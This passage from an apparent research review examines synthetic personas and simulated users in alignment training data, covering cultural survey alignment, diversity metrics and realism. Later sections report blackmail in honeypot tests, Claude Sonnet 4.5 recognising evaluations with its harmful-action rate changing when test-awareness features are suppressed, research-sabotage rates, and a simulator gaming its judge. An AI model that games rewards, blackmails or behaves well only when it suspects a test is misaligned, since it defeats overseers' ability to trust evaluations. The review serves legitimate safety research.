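Alignment rose in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity was 37.9 among real people and between 17.5 and 31.2 in the original models, but below 11 in every model after training. Real respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, and the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7.

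A model can score higher on alignment by giving less diverse answers. Suppose that 60% of people in a country answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and that nothing in their descriptions indicates who gave which answer. A model that says yes for everyone is right 60% of the time. A model that says yes for a random 60% of the personas reproduces the country's distribution exactly, but matches individuals only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A score that compares one person at a time therefore favours the model that never gives the minority's answer.

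This can't be the whole explanation, because the trained models didn't always settle on the majority's answer. Asked about trusting people of another nationality, 53.8% of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning compresses cultural information into a narrow part of the network, but their evidence is only suggestive. They also didn't test DPO.

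### Learning from users who don't exist

Invented people can be useful without representing anyone. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that adapts to a user after seeing a few of the user's choices. A model needs many users with different tastes to practise this, but they don't have to be a representative sample of real people.

The 1,500 personas were generated from combinations of age, gender and region. Some of the generated questions were ones anyone might ask, and others suited a particular group. For each question, a model listed several viewpoints and wrote a reply for each. GPT-4o then chose between replies on behalf of each persona.

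The short descriptions often left the choice open, so a persona might prefer vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a reply at random and added a detail to the persona that would justify the same choice later. One finished persona is a 46-year-old journalist who likes sustainable practices, unusual travel and feng shui. The added details made the choices much more predictable. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty with a maximum of 0.69 for a choice between two options, fell from 0.64 to 0.13. This consistency comes partly from the random picks, and real people are unlikely to be as consistent.

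The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on these choices. GPT-4o rated its replies better than the original model's 82.6% of the time for synthetic users who were not in the training data. The researchers then recruited 50 real people online. Each first chose between pairs of replies, and the model used these choices to tailor its answers to new questions. People preferred the tailored answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) 72.3% of the time. Measured from an even 50% split, the advantage over the original model was a little over half as large with real people as with synthetic users, though the two figures are hard to compare exactly because an AI judged the first and people judged the second.

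This success doesn't show that synthetic users hold the same preferences as the people they resemble, because the real participants supplied their own choices and the model only had to interpret them. Singh and colleagues also deliberately kept values out of the human study, asking instead about matters such as travel, where reinforcing a user's bias would do little harm. They report some benefit on Kirk and colleagues' PRISM data, which does cover values, but whether people would welcome tailored answers about religion or euthanasia remains largely untested.

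If a model has to guess people's choices, it will guess better for some than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to spend a limited budget for asking people directly. Suppose that a small model puts the probability that a person prefers reply A at p, and that several larger models put it at μ on average. The expected error of the small model's guess is then

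μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If p and μ are both 0.9, the error is 0.09. If p is 0.9 and μ is only 0.4, the error is 0.49, so asking the person is worth more. The method also favours asking people whose preferences the small model predicts badly overall, and people in any group the developer has singled out. With true answers for 20% of the comparisons, it closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on guesses alone and training on true answers alone. The "people" in this experiment were the synthetic users from *FSPO*, so their true answers also came from a model, and the answers of real populations may be harder to guess.

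### When does representing a group become stereotyping it?

Even an accurate average becomes a stereotype when a model applies it to someone who didn't ask for it. This problem would remain even if measurements showed that generated personas don't exaggerate the differences between groups. In the survey data that Zhang and colleagues used, on average only half the respondents gave the most common answer to a question, so a model that assumed that answer for everyone would misjudge the other half.

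Ignoring national tendencies also causes problems. When users don't state their values, a model still relies on some default, which is mostly Western. Agarwal and colleagues argue that ignoring what is common in a country flattens real cultural differences. An adviser who knows that adult children in a country usually support their parents will give better advice on a household budget there, and users shouldn't have to explain their society each time they ask a question.

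The right balance depends on what the model is for. A health ministry that wants to know how the public might receive a new vaccine needs the full range of opinion, including views that few people hold. Someone who asks whether to leave the family business needs advice about their own family. The national average serves neither well, because it leaves out the minority views the ministry needs and may push the individual towards a majority view they have already rejected.

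Comments from the PLURAL evaluators show how easily the aims diverge. For a question about planning a family reunion, the trained model suggested a WhatsApp group to keep relatives in touch. An Indian evaluator praised this as "quintessentially Indian", but might have tired of the suggestion if every answer included it. A Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society values harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Such a person could call a reply typical of Japan and still not want it. The evaluation measured only typicality, because a small group of evaluators can't establish what a whole nation values.

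PLURAL keeps each respondent's answers and background, so later researchers could train models that reflect individuals or the spread of answers within a country. Agarwal and colleagues leave open which of these a model should reflect by default.

### A majority against equality

Training improved the match with GLOBE on seven of the nine dimensions. It worsened the match on humane orientation (kindness and generosity) and hardly changed it on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's earlier safety training may be keeping the model's answers from changing. Matching some countries more closely would require answers that give men more right to a job than women.

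The dataset contains such arguments. If a respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men should come first when jobs are scarce, the pipeline generated advice consistent with that view and marked it as the better answer. The researchers defend this as a way to avoid imposing their own values, and they leave others to decide how to use the data.

There is a good case for keeping these answers. A dataset without the opinions its makers dislike no longer describes the people who took part, and the makers mostly work in the countries whose influence the project was meant to reduce. If they may remove views on women's work, it is hard to say why they should keep views on obedience or divorce. A model trained without the excluded opinions would also mislead a journalist or a women's organisation that wants to know what opposition it faces.

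But an opinion can be common among survey respondents and still be unjust. The women who would lose the jobs are also part of the population, and in a national average other respondents can outvote them on a question about their own lives. The pipeline also turns one respondent's ticked box into several persuasive replies, because the instructions ask for a strong argument on each side. A model trained on those replies could argue for inequality more fluently than the respondent ever did, and do so to people who had asked only for advice.

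Part of the conflict goes away if the model describes a view without recommending it. It can tell a user that many people in a country would give a scarce job to a man, and describe what a woman who applies may face. But the conflict remains when a woman asks whether she should give up her job so that an unemployed brother-in-law can have it. A developer can use the survey to predict what her neighbours would say, but still has to decide whether the model should say the same.

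## How diverse is data written by personas?

A developer who asks a model for an ethical dilemma 10,000 times will get far fewer than 10,000 different dilemmas. If the software always picks the most likely next token, the same request produces the same text every time. Picking tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, adds some variety, but the most probable ideas still dominate. A dilemma with a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up takes an average of 10,000 requests to appear, and by then the model may have written thousands of dilemmas on a common subject, such as a colleague's expenses.

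A setting called temperature can narrow the range further. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. If three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04, making the rarest word less than half as likely. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used this temperature to generate user messages for a training set with Google's Gemma 2 9B. Without personas, 45.7% of the messages were repeats, compared with 0.7% when every request had a different persona. The remaining repeats came only from refusals to write for certain personas.

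Personas therefore stop a model from writing the same message over and over. It is harder to tell whether the messages differ in ways that matter, especially when the data is about values.

### A billion personas

Researchers had already tried to vary the request by including different example texts or different topics from a list. New texts tend to stay close to the examples, however, and nobody can list every topic. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, used descriptions of people instead, because almost any request can include one and the web offers a nearly endless supply. They built their collection, PersonaHub, in three steps:

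1. **From text to persona.** A model reads a web page and describes someone who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A guideline on giving injections to children leads to a paediatric nurse.
2. **From persona to persona.** Some people, such as young children and beggars, leave few traces on the web. The model therefore describes people with a close relationship to an existing persona. The nurse leads to a chronically ill child, and a worker at a shelter leads to a beggar. The researchers repeated this step six times, after the theory that six acquaintances connect any two people.
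3. **Removing duplicates.** Software compares the personas' words and then their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It discards a persona if its similarity to another is above 0.9 on either comparison.

This left 1,015,863,523 personas, most of them one or two sentences long. To use one, the researchers add it to a request, such as a request to create a difficult maths problem "with the following persona: a chemical kinetics researcher". To get user messages, they ask the model to guess what the persona would ask an assistant to do. They can also add a few real messages as examples, each with a persona inferred from it. This takes more work but produces messages that look more like those of real users.

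Ge and colleagues tested whether different personas lead to different texts. They took 100 pairs of personas at each of several levels of similarity, had a model write a maths problem for each persona, and compared the problems. The problems were usually less alike than the personas. Even among pairs of personas with a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. Ge and colleagues concluded that PersonaHub can keep data diverse even at a billion examples.

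The test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It compared two problems at a time, but the larger a dataset is, the more likely each problem is to have a close match in it. Problems can also have different settings but the same mathematics. In one published example, a linguist seats eight people evenly around a table and wants to know the distance between neighbours. A chef could ask the same question. In data about values, a nurse, an accountant and a ship's engineer might each discover that a friend has falsified a record. The three dilemmas would share little vocabulary, but the same advice could answer all of them.

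The problems also became more alike when the request specified a subject (finance and probability). A request for dilemmas about honesty similarly restricts the subject, so personas may add less variety to it than to open requests.

Persona collections have continued to grow. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records that use a common set of 1,290 attributes and are intended for simulations and product tests. The number of personas limits how many different requests there can be, but the variety of the data still depends on what the model writes in response.

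### How to measure variety

Two invented datasets, each with three questions, show how the common measures work.

| Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|
| Should I report my friend to the manager? | Should I report my friend to the manager? |
| Should I report my cousin to the manager? | Is eating meat wrong if animals live well? |
| Should I report my boss to the manager? | Must grown children pay for their parents' care? |

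The **compression ratio** uses the fact that software can store repetitive text in less space:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A very simple compressor could store each word as one unit, and also use just one unit for any run of two or more words that it has stored before. Both datasets have 24 words. In dataset A, the first question takes 8 units. The second takes 3 ("Should I report my", "cousin" and "to the manager"), and so does the third. The total is 14, so the compression ratio is 24/14, or about 1.71. Dataset B has no repeated runs, so its ratio is 24/24 = 1. Real compressors work on characters and find repetition in any English text, so their ratios are higher, but a lower ratio still means more variety.

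**N-gram diversity** counts runs of words directly. An n-gram is a run of n words, and the score adds up the share of n-grams that are distinct, for runs of one to four words. Dataset B gets the maximum of 4. Dataset A gets

10/24 + 11/21 + 12/18 + 13/15 ≈ 2.47

**Self-repetition** rises when the same long runs turn up in different texts, as "Should I report my" does in dataset A.

**Embedding similarity** compares meanings instead of words. If a and b are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine similarity is

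cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A homogenisation score averages a related comparison over many pairs of texts, so a high score means that the texts are alike.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared diversity measures on English texts. Compression ratios, which are fast to calculate, captured much the same information as slower counts of overlapping n-grams, so a few measures are enough for most purposes.

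### Personas compared with people

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) applied these measures to PersonaHub. It first compared two sets of instructions written by people, Dolly and No Robots, with two written by models using personas, one from PersonaHub and one from Tülu 3, an open project for training assistants.

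| Instructions | Compression ratio | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Homogenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (people) | 2.58 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots (people) | 2.47 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| PersonaHub | 2.84 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 (personas) | 3.20 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

Both human datasets were more diverse than both persona datasets on all of these measures and on a fifth, which compresses the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. A billion personas had therefore not made model-written instructions as varied as those of ordinary people. The personas may still have helped, since the comparison didn't include instructions that the same models had written without them.

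The second experiment looked at models' answers to 100 creative writing prompts from Dolly, using 100 personas from PersonaHub. The models answered each prompt without a persona, with a full persona, and with only the persona's first clause. For example, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". For the two persona conditions, the researchers matched prompts with personas at random 100 times and averaged the scores. The table shows results without a word limit.

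| Answers | Compression ratio | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no persona | 2.77 | 2.87 | 1.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short persona | 2.71 | 2.85 | 2.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full persona | 2.71 | 2.84 | 2.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no persona | 2.36 | 3.15 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3, short persona | 2.30 | 3.23 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3, full persona | 2.27 | 3.26 | 0.59 |

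Personas made the answers of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, more varied on all three measures. With personas, the compression ratio of Llama's answers improved slightly, but the model repeated long phrases more often. Two smaller Llama models also repeated long phrases more often. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase variety only in larger models. However, only one model had more than 70 billion parameters, so the cause could also be some other difference between DeepSeek and Llama.

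Stock openings may explain some of the repetition. When asked about day trips from San Francisco, Llama began its answer with "As a PR manager" for both versions of the persona. The persona changed the manner of the answers, but Llama still recommended Palm Springs both times, as it had without a persona, even though Palm Springs is hundreds of miles away and too far for a day trip.

The extra detail in the full personas made almost no difference. The researchers compared embeddings of DeepSeek's answers to the same prompt under the full and short personas, and found a mean similarity of 0.79. This figure is hard to interpret because two answers to the same question will always have something in common, and the researchers give no comparison figure for two unrelated personas. Longer prompts also tended to produce more similar answers (correlation 0.36), which suggests that a detailed prompt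 can override the persona. Value-laden examples often have detailed prompts because a dilemma needs some background.

### Different words, same values

Variety of words is different from variety of values. The replies "You should report your friend" and "You should not report your friend" share almost all their words, so a dataset full of such pairs would compress very well even though it contained both sides of every argument. Conversely, a hundred replies to the nurse who suspects a friend of stealing morphine could be worded quite differently and all recommend a formal report. Kambhatla and colleagues mainly measured variety of words and left variety of meaning as an open question.

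Evidence on values has to come from what personas choose or believe. Training a model on PersonaHub's Indian personas moved it less than half as far towards India's published values as training it on real survey answers. In *Persona Generators* (2026), Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind put personas made by existing methods into a scene after a car crash. The characters were polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Paglieri and colleagues call this narrowing mode collapse and attribute it partly to training on human feedback.

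### Choosing the opinion before the person

Most methods for simulating a population try to match how common each opinion is. Paglieri and colleagues wanted to cover the whole range of opinions instead, including rare ones, because unusual users often expose failures that average users don't.

Their generator is a short program that works with a language model. It takes a situation, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and two or three scales on which people differ. The program first assigns each persona a position on every scale, and then the model writes a persona to match. For the morphine case, the scales might be loyalty to friends and trust in institutions. The program could specify high loyalty and low trust, a combination the model might never produce by itself.

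To score a generator, the researchers had 25 of its personas answer a questionnaire on a five-point scale. They averaged each persona's answers for each attribute the questionnaire measured, which placed the persona at a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Six measures describe how well the points fill this space, including coverage, the distance between personas and the size of the largest gap. The AlphaEvolve system had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the generator's code for 500 rounds and kept the versions that scored best.

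On ten questionnaires that this search had not used, the best program's coverage was 82%, compared with 65% for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for the same purpose. The researchers also compared 100 personas with 1,000 real people on a test of the five main personality traits, which the search had not used. The best program's personas covered 62.9% of the human range, and Claude's covered 54.1%. Nemotron Personas, a collection based on US population statistics, covered 51.5%, and personas with only a name covered 28.1%. A separate group of real people covered 91.1%, so even the best program's personas covered about a third less than real people did.

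The search also changed what the descriptions contain. The starting program explained each persona through childhood memories. Most of the best programs replaced these with the persona's beliefs, rules for everyday decisions and examples of behaviour, often in the first person. This may explain why the detail in PersonaHub's descriptions added so little variety. Knowing that a PR manager writes press releases for influencers doesn't help predict whether that person would report a friend.

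Paglieri and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that personas can express a wide range of opinions, but they didn't train a model on the personas. Their main measure depends on questionnaires that Gemini wrote and on answers from the same model that wrote the personas. A person's answers about personality also reveal only a little about their moral views. Covering every opinion gives rare views as much space as common ones, so anyone who wants to represent a population would have to adjust the proportions afterwards.

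### Adding hundreds of attributes

In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make personas more varied by making them much more detailed. They had a model select about 62,000 exchanges from chatbot conversations in which personal information would improve the answer. From these it extracted a tree of 8,496 attributes, with branches such as lifestyle, then food preference, then vegan.

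To build a persona, the software takes age, place, occupation and similar facts from fixed tables, because a model tends to pick the majority culture when it chooses them itself. The model then generates the person's values, an attitude to life, one to three life stories and then hobbies. Further attributes come from the tree. For every five closely related to the persona's core, the software picks three less related and two distant ones, to add some surprises. A finished persona has about 200 attributes.

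GPT-4o rated how unusual each persona was on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepPersona's personas averaged 4.12 and PersonaHub's averaged 2.50. These ratings are weak evidence of variety across a whole set, because GPT-4o rated one persona at a time, and many personas could be unusual in the same way.

The comparison with the World Values Survey is more informative. The researchers simulated 100 people for each of six countries, asked them six questions, and compared the spread of answers with the real one. One of their measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

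D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of simulated people who answered x or lower on the scale, and G(x) is the same share among real people. Averaged over the six countries, D was 0.57 when the prompt named only the country and 0.32 with DeepPersona. So even with DeepPersona, the simulated share was off by an average of about 32 percentage points at the point on the scale where the two shares differed most. OpenCharacter, an earlier method with fewer attributes, reached 0.37 and matched or beat DeepPersona on several other figures.

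It isn't clear that depth caused the improvement, since taking basic facts from tables may also have helped. Wang and colleagues varied the number of attributes only in a test of personalised advice, where 200 to 250 worked best and 300 did worse. They didn't measure the variety of training examples written by these personas or train a model on any.

### Branching without personas

A developer teaching a model to follow a constitution needs data in which the users and situations vary as much as possible but the assistant's values stay the same. The data that Kutasov and colleagues made to teach Claude its constitution varies mainly in the form of the documents.

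Claude first lists a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then divides these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. For each subtype, Claude writes several documents in one session, so that it can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them. A new copy of Claude rewrites every draft, and a final step scores the documents and removes those that conflict with the constitution.

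Branching and personas both work because each request is for something different. With branching, the developer can also check the list of types for gaps before generating any documents. The instructions specify a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution. They also ban seven common names, among them Chen, Sarah and Emily, which suggests that branching alone doesn't prevent repetition.

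Training on a varied collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced blackmail in the honeypot tests from over 60% of runs to 25%. Kutasov and colleagues believe the variety of formats contributed to this, but they don't report a diversity score for the collection or compare it with an equal amount of text from a single unbranched request. Maiya and colleagues made the prose in their character data more varied by letting two copies of a model talk to each other.

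### Does more variety make better training data?

No one appears to have trained models on value-laden datasets that differ only in how varied they are. The closest evidence comes from experiments on general helpfulness.

Yin and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B produce an entire training set by itself. For each persona from PersonaHub, the model wrote one user message and two answers, then chose the better one. They then trained the model on these preference pairs with a method related to DPO that corrects for length. They repeated the process with messages written without personas and with messages from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. An LLM judge compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

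| Source of the user messages | Repeated messages | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 39.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 0.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma without personas | 45.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemma with personas | 0.7% | 72.3% |

Personas added almost ten points, but the model had already gained 23, about 70% of the total improvement, from messages of which nearly half were repeats. UltraFeedback had no repeats and did worst. Yin and colleagues suspect that its mathematical and reasoning questions were too hard for Gemma to answer correctly. The choice of judge mattered more than the personas did. When Llama 3 8B, instead of Gemma, chose the better answers, the win rate fell to about 34%, lower than before training. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 60,000 examples brought no further gain, so this method needed only a tiny part of PersonaHub.

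Personas can also improve a dataset by making the questions harder. For *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote difficult questions for expert personas from PersonaHub, in fields such as medicine and law. Llama 3 8B had a win rate, corrected for answer length, of 13.8% after training on 10,000 examples written without personas, and 31.0% after training on the same number written with expert personas. It reached 21.9% with personas and easy questions, which were about as difficult as those written without personas. The personas seem to have helped even at the same difficulty, although this advantage disappears without the length correction.

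The full set of 30,000 questions is less varied than Magpie-Pro, another model-written dataset. The average distance between a question's embedding and its nearest neighbour is 0.497, compared with 0.598 for Magpie-Pro. Llama still had a higher win rate after training on the 30,000 questions (32.8%) than after training on Magpie-Pro (24.1%), even though Magpie-Pro has ten times as many examples.

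## How realistic are the people and situations?

Realism is separate from variety, because ten thousand different users can all write in a way that no real person does. Realism has three parts: how a person writes, what the person knows, and whether the situation could occur. An example can be realistic in one respect but not in another, such as a rambling, misspelled message that describes a plot from a spy film, or an everyday quarrel between neighbours that reads like a legal brief.

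### How invented users write

Kutasov and colleagues published the guidance they gave Claude for improving its invented prompts, which describes the faults they had seen. Many user messages opened with "Hi there" or the user's name, which people rarely do when writing to a chatbot. They were long and well organised, whereas people tend to ask a short question or give facts in no particular order. They also explained background that a real user would leave out.

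An invented message from the nurse who suspects a friend of stealing morphine shows all of these faults:

> Hi there! My name is Sarah Chen, and I'm a registered nurse on a busy surgical ward. I'm facing a difficult ethical dilemma. Over the past month, I have twice seen a colleague, who is also a close friend, sign out morphine that no patient received. On the one hand, I want to support my friend through a hard time. On the other hand, I have a duty to protect my patients. How should I balance these obligations?

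A more lifelike version might be:

> someone on my ward signed out morphine twice this month and im pretty sure nobody got it. shes a mate and shes having an awful year. can i just talk to her first or do i have to report it

The two messages differ in tone and in how much moral reasoning they leave to the assistant. In the first, the writer names both duties and asks the assistant to balance them. The second doesn't mention the duty to patients, so the assistant has to think of it unaided. It also has to guess that the writer is probably a nurse, and perhaps ask whether anyone went without pain relief. If the student is supposed to learn to notice who is affected, the second message gives it more practice.

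Rewriting didn't remove every fault. In the published conversation about the power grid, which Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, the user gives no name and writes fairly casually. But the message is still more than 200 words long, in four orderly paragraphs, and includes a job title, the history of the rule and the number of customers who lost power. The guidance for Claude calls for less context, but also for messages that are informative enough for a meaningful answer. A very short message may only lead the assistant to ask for more details, which reveals little about its values.

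System prompts also had faults. Many began with "You are", and some described the model as having tools or records that it could detect were missing. The model then disputed the premise instead of addressing the dilemma, and a student model trained on such answers could learn to do the same. Kutasov and colleagues advised explaining how the model would get the information, or pasting it into the user's message as if the user had copied it from somewhere. For an implausible role, such as president of the United States, they preferred to tell the model that it was role-playing.

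Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 may give another reason to be open about role-play. They found an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity, that responds to scams and false identities. The feature also became active when a user asked the model to play a human character, even for harmless call-centre practice. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model was treating the role-play as deceptive or only checking for deception, and it recommends explaining to models when role-play is acceptable.

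Names are a smaller problem and easy to spot. A model that invents a person tends to choose a likely name, so the same few names recur. The ban on common names in the documents about Claude's constitution came with an instruction to choose unusual, memorable ones. One of the banned names, Chen, also appears in the blackmail test. If a student model sees the name Chen mostly in staged dilemmas, it could learn to treat the name as a sign that a dilemma is staged. But banning common names is also unrealistic, because many people in real offices have them. Drawing names from population tables would avoid both problems.

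Rewriting the prompts to make them more natural had little effect on the honeypot scores. But the honeypots are staged too, so these scores can't show how well the data prepares a model for real users.

### Measuring the difference in style

*ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written text with what people wrote in the same contexts. A model trained on ordinary instruction data wrote about twice as much as the people. It often used headings and bullet points, and began with phrases such as "I'd be happy to". The researchers attribute this to training models to be helpful, which pulls them towards the wordy, agreeable style of an assistant.

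They then trained Qwen3 models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chatbot logs and online discussions. To check the effect, they measured perplexity on human text that the models hadn't seen:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ) )

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens a person wrote. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. On conversations, the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 14.2 to 7.6. The trained models' responses were also about as long as people's, and stock openings became less than half as common.

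Rewarding realism directly was harder. In one set of tasks, an LLM judge subtracted points for each mistake in a simulated person's reply. The model learned to answer "I'm fine", which contains almost nothing to mark as wrong, so the researchers replaced that reward. In 20% to 25% of conversations simulating social encounters, the model had its characters announce that their relationship deserved a perfect score. This almost disappeared after the researchers penalised it.

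### What each speaker knows

A realistic character knows only what that person could know. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou and colleagues examined what happens when the model writing a conversation has information that the characters could not have. They used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, which are long out of date, but much of the problem comes from the set-up rather than the models.

The researchers placed their 40 characters in 90 social scenarios. They compared conversations scripted by one model, conversations between separate speakers, and conversations between separate speakers who could see each other's goals and secrets.

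When the characters haggled over a purchase, 94% of the scripted conversations ended in a sale, compared with 30% of those between separate speakers. Suppose a buyer hopes to pay $80 for a chair and the seller hopes to get $90. Separate speakers are each given only their own target. The buyer may offer $70 and the seller may refuse to go below $95, so one of them walks away. A model that scripts both sides has both targets, so it can have the buyer offer $85 and the seller accept without either having to persuade the other.

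Seeing the other side's goals explains only part of the easy agreement. In another task, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Separate speakers who could see each other's information did about as well as the script. At haggling, they did significantly worse than the script, even though they knew each other's targets. Some of the easy agreement therefore seems to come from one writer controlling both decisions.

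Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the scripts passed these habits on to it. When separate copies of the trained model haggled, 93% of their conversations ended in a sale. Their score for achieving their goals rose, probably because they had become more agreeable rather than better at negotiating. In the party task they hardly improved. The scripts usually mentioned the shared friend about 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for separate speakers. A trained copy also guessed names right away, but it no longer had the information to pick the correct one. In one published conversation it tried Chris and then Demetrius, and neither guess helped.

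Human readers might not have caught the problem, because they found the scripted conversations more natural than those between separate speakers, who were wordy and repetitive. A developer who kept the most natural-sounding dialogues would have kept the ones in which characters know things they couldn't know. After fine-tuning, the separate speakers sounded as natural as the scripts.

A scripted talk between the nurse and the friend could go wrong in the same way if the friend confesses and agrees to treatment after one gentle question. A student model trained on many such scenes would learn that a kind opening is enough, and would be of little help to a nurse whose friend denies everything. Giving each character a separate model and private information would help if the developer also keeps some of the conversations that fail.

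### Simulated users who help too much

Using separate models doesn't solve the problem if the model playing the user still behaves like an assistant. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MIMESIS* with customer-service tasks, keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent and changing only the customer.

| Who played the customer | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|
| Real people | 63.6% |
| Three leading commercial models | 82.4–84.4% |
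| Qwen3.5 9B, without special training | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, without special training | 47.6% |

The agent's success rate with simulators trained for the purpose was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real people. The commercial models made the agent's job too easy, most likely because they were more explicit and cooperative than real customers.

In a separate comparison with records of real users, GPT-5.5 scored 99.3 out of 100 for matching the user's persona. Claude Opus 5, the best commercial model overall, scored only 69.5 for how the user interacted and gave out information, and 72.5 for pacing. A model can therefore match a persona almost perfectly and still not behave like a person, and longer descriptions are unlikely to fix this.

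Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations. Some of these included people's notes on why they had sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They used the notes to identify 13 awkward habits, such as hiding how one will judge an answer, gradually changing the request and refusing to clarify it. They rewarded the simulator for showing these habits and penalised it for describing them instead. It scored about 91 for both information and pacing.

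Agents trained with MIMESIS as the user also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 in that role. They averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1, and did better with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users, but no real people took part in that last test.

Research on simulated users has focused on tasks such as changing a flight, and conversations about moral questions may be harder to simulate. A customer may forget to mention a booking number, but a nurse who once covered for a friend may hide it out of shame, and an adviser would have to earn the nurse's trust to hear about it.

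### Whether the situation could occur

A realistic character can still be in an unlikely situation. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), researchers asked 100 people to rate the realism of test scenarios, many of them machine-generated. The average rating was 4.10 out of 5, but reviewers had already removed unrealistic scenarios. Extreme cases scored lower on plausibility.

A stricter test compares a simulation with the real interaction it imitates. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes the realism of a task from the realism of its environment, such as the files and tool results that the model sees. To isolate the environment, the researchers collected 50 real coding sessions and had a model re-create each one from the user's first message. A judge then compared each real session with its re-creation twice, with the order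 switched the second time. Both versions started from the same real task, so any difference had to come from how the re-creation continued.

A situation can also be perfectly possible and still give itself away, because it is much more common in tests than in life. The odds that a model is in a test, given what it sees, are

odds = [ P(test) / P(real) ] × [ P(scenario | test) / P(scenario | real) ]

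Suppose, using invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 is a test. One test in ten involves a planned shutdown and compromising emails about the person in charge, but only one real conversation in ten million does. The odds that a conversation with these features is a test are then about (1/10,000) × (0.1/0.0000001) = 100 to 1. Better names and untidier emails would not change these odds much. A duller temptation, such as altering a ward's error count before an inspection, would be much weaker evidence of a test.

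### Claude Sonnet 4.5 notices the tests

Training on staged moral tests might teach a model to recognise them. The main evidence concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two commercial Claude models that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots (the other is Haiku 4.5). The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model before release, reports that the model often remarked that a situation looked like a test. It refused or commented for that reason in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, a model that plays users and sets up scenarios.

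In scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 16.6% of the time without being asked, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked it directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 was no better than its predecessors at telling tests from real use, so it had apparently only become more prone to raise the possibility.

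Some of Claude's suspicions that a scenario was artificial were reasonable. One simulated user stated a strong political opinion, then switched to the opposite view as soon as Claude added some nuance, three times in a row. Claude replied that people don't change their minds like that. In another scenario, which was artificial, Claude was suspicious partly because it was working autonomously and could edit configuration files. Both are fairly common in real use, so the same reasoning could lead Claude to mistake real situations for artificial ones.

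Anthropic then tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour by suppressing internal features connected with fakery, fiction and testing, and counting the model's harmful actions. The honeypots in the first row closely resembled those used in training.

| Test | Mentioned a test | Harmful actions | With features suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
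| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Suppressing ten random features caused no harmful actions on the synthetic honeypots, so the result there probably wasn't caused only by general disruption. Recognizing tests seems to account for much of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on these honeypots, but only a small part of the improvement on research sabotage. Alexa Pan therefore argued in a post on the AI Alignment Forum that the model's better scores partly reflect its awareness of being tested. Anthropic agrees that this awareness explains some of the improvement, but maintains that the model is also better behaved.

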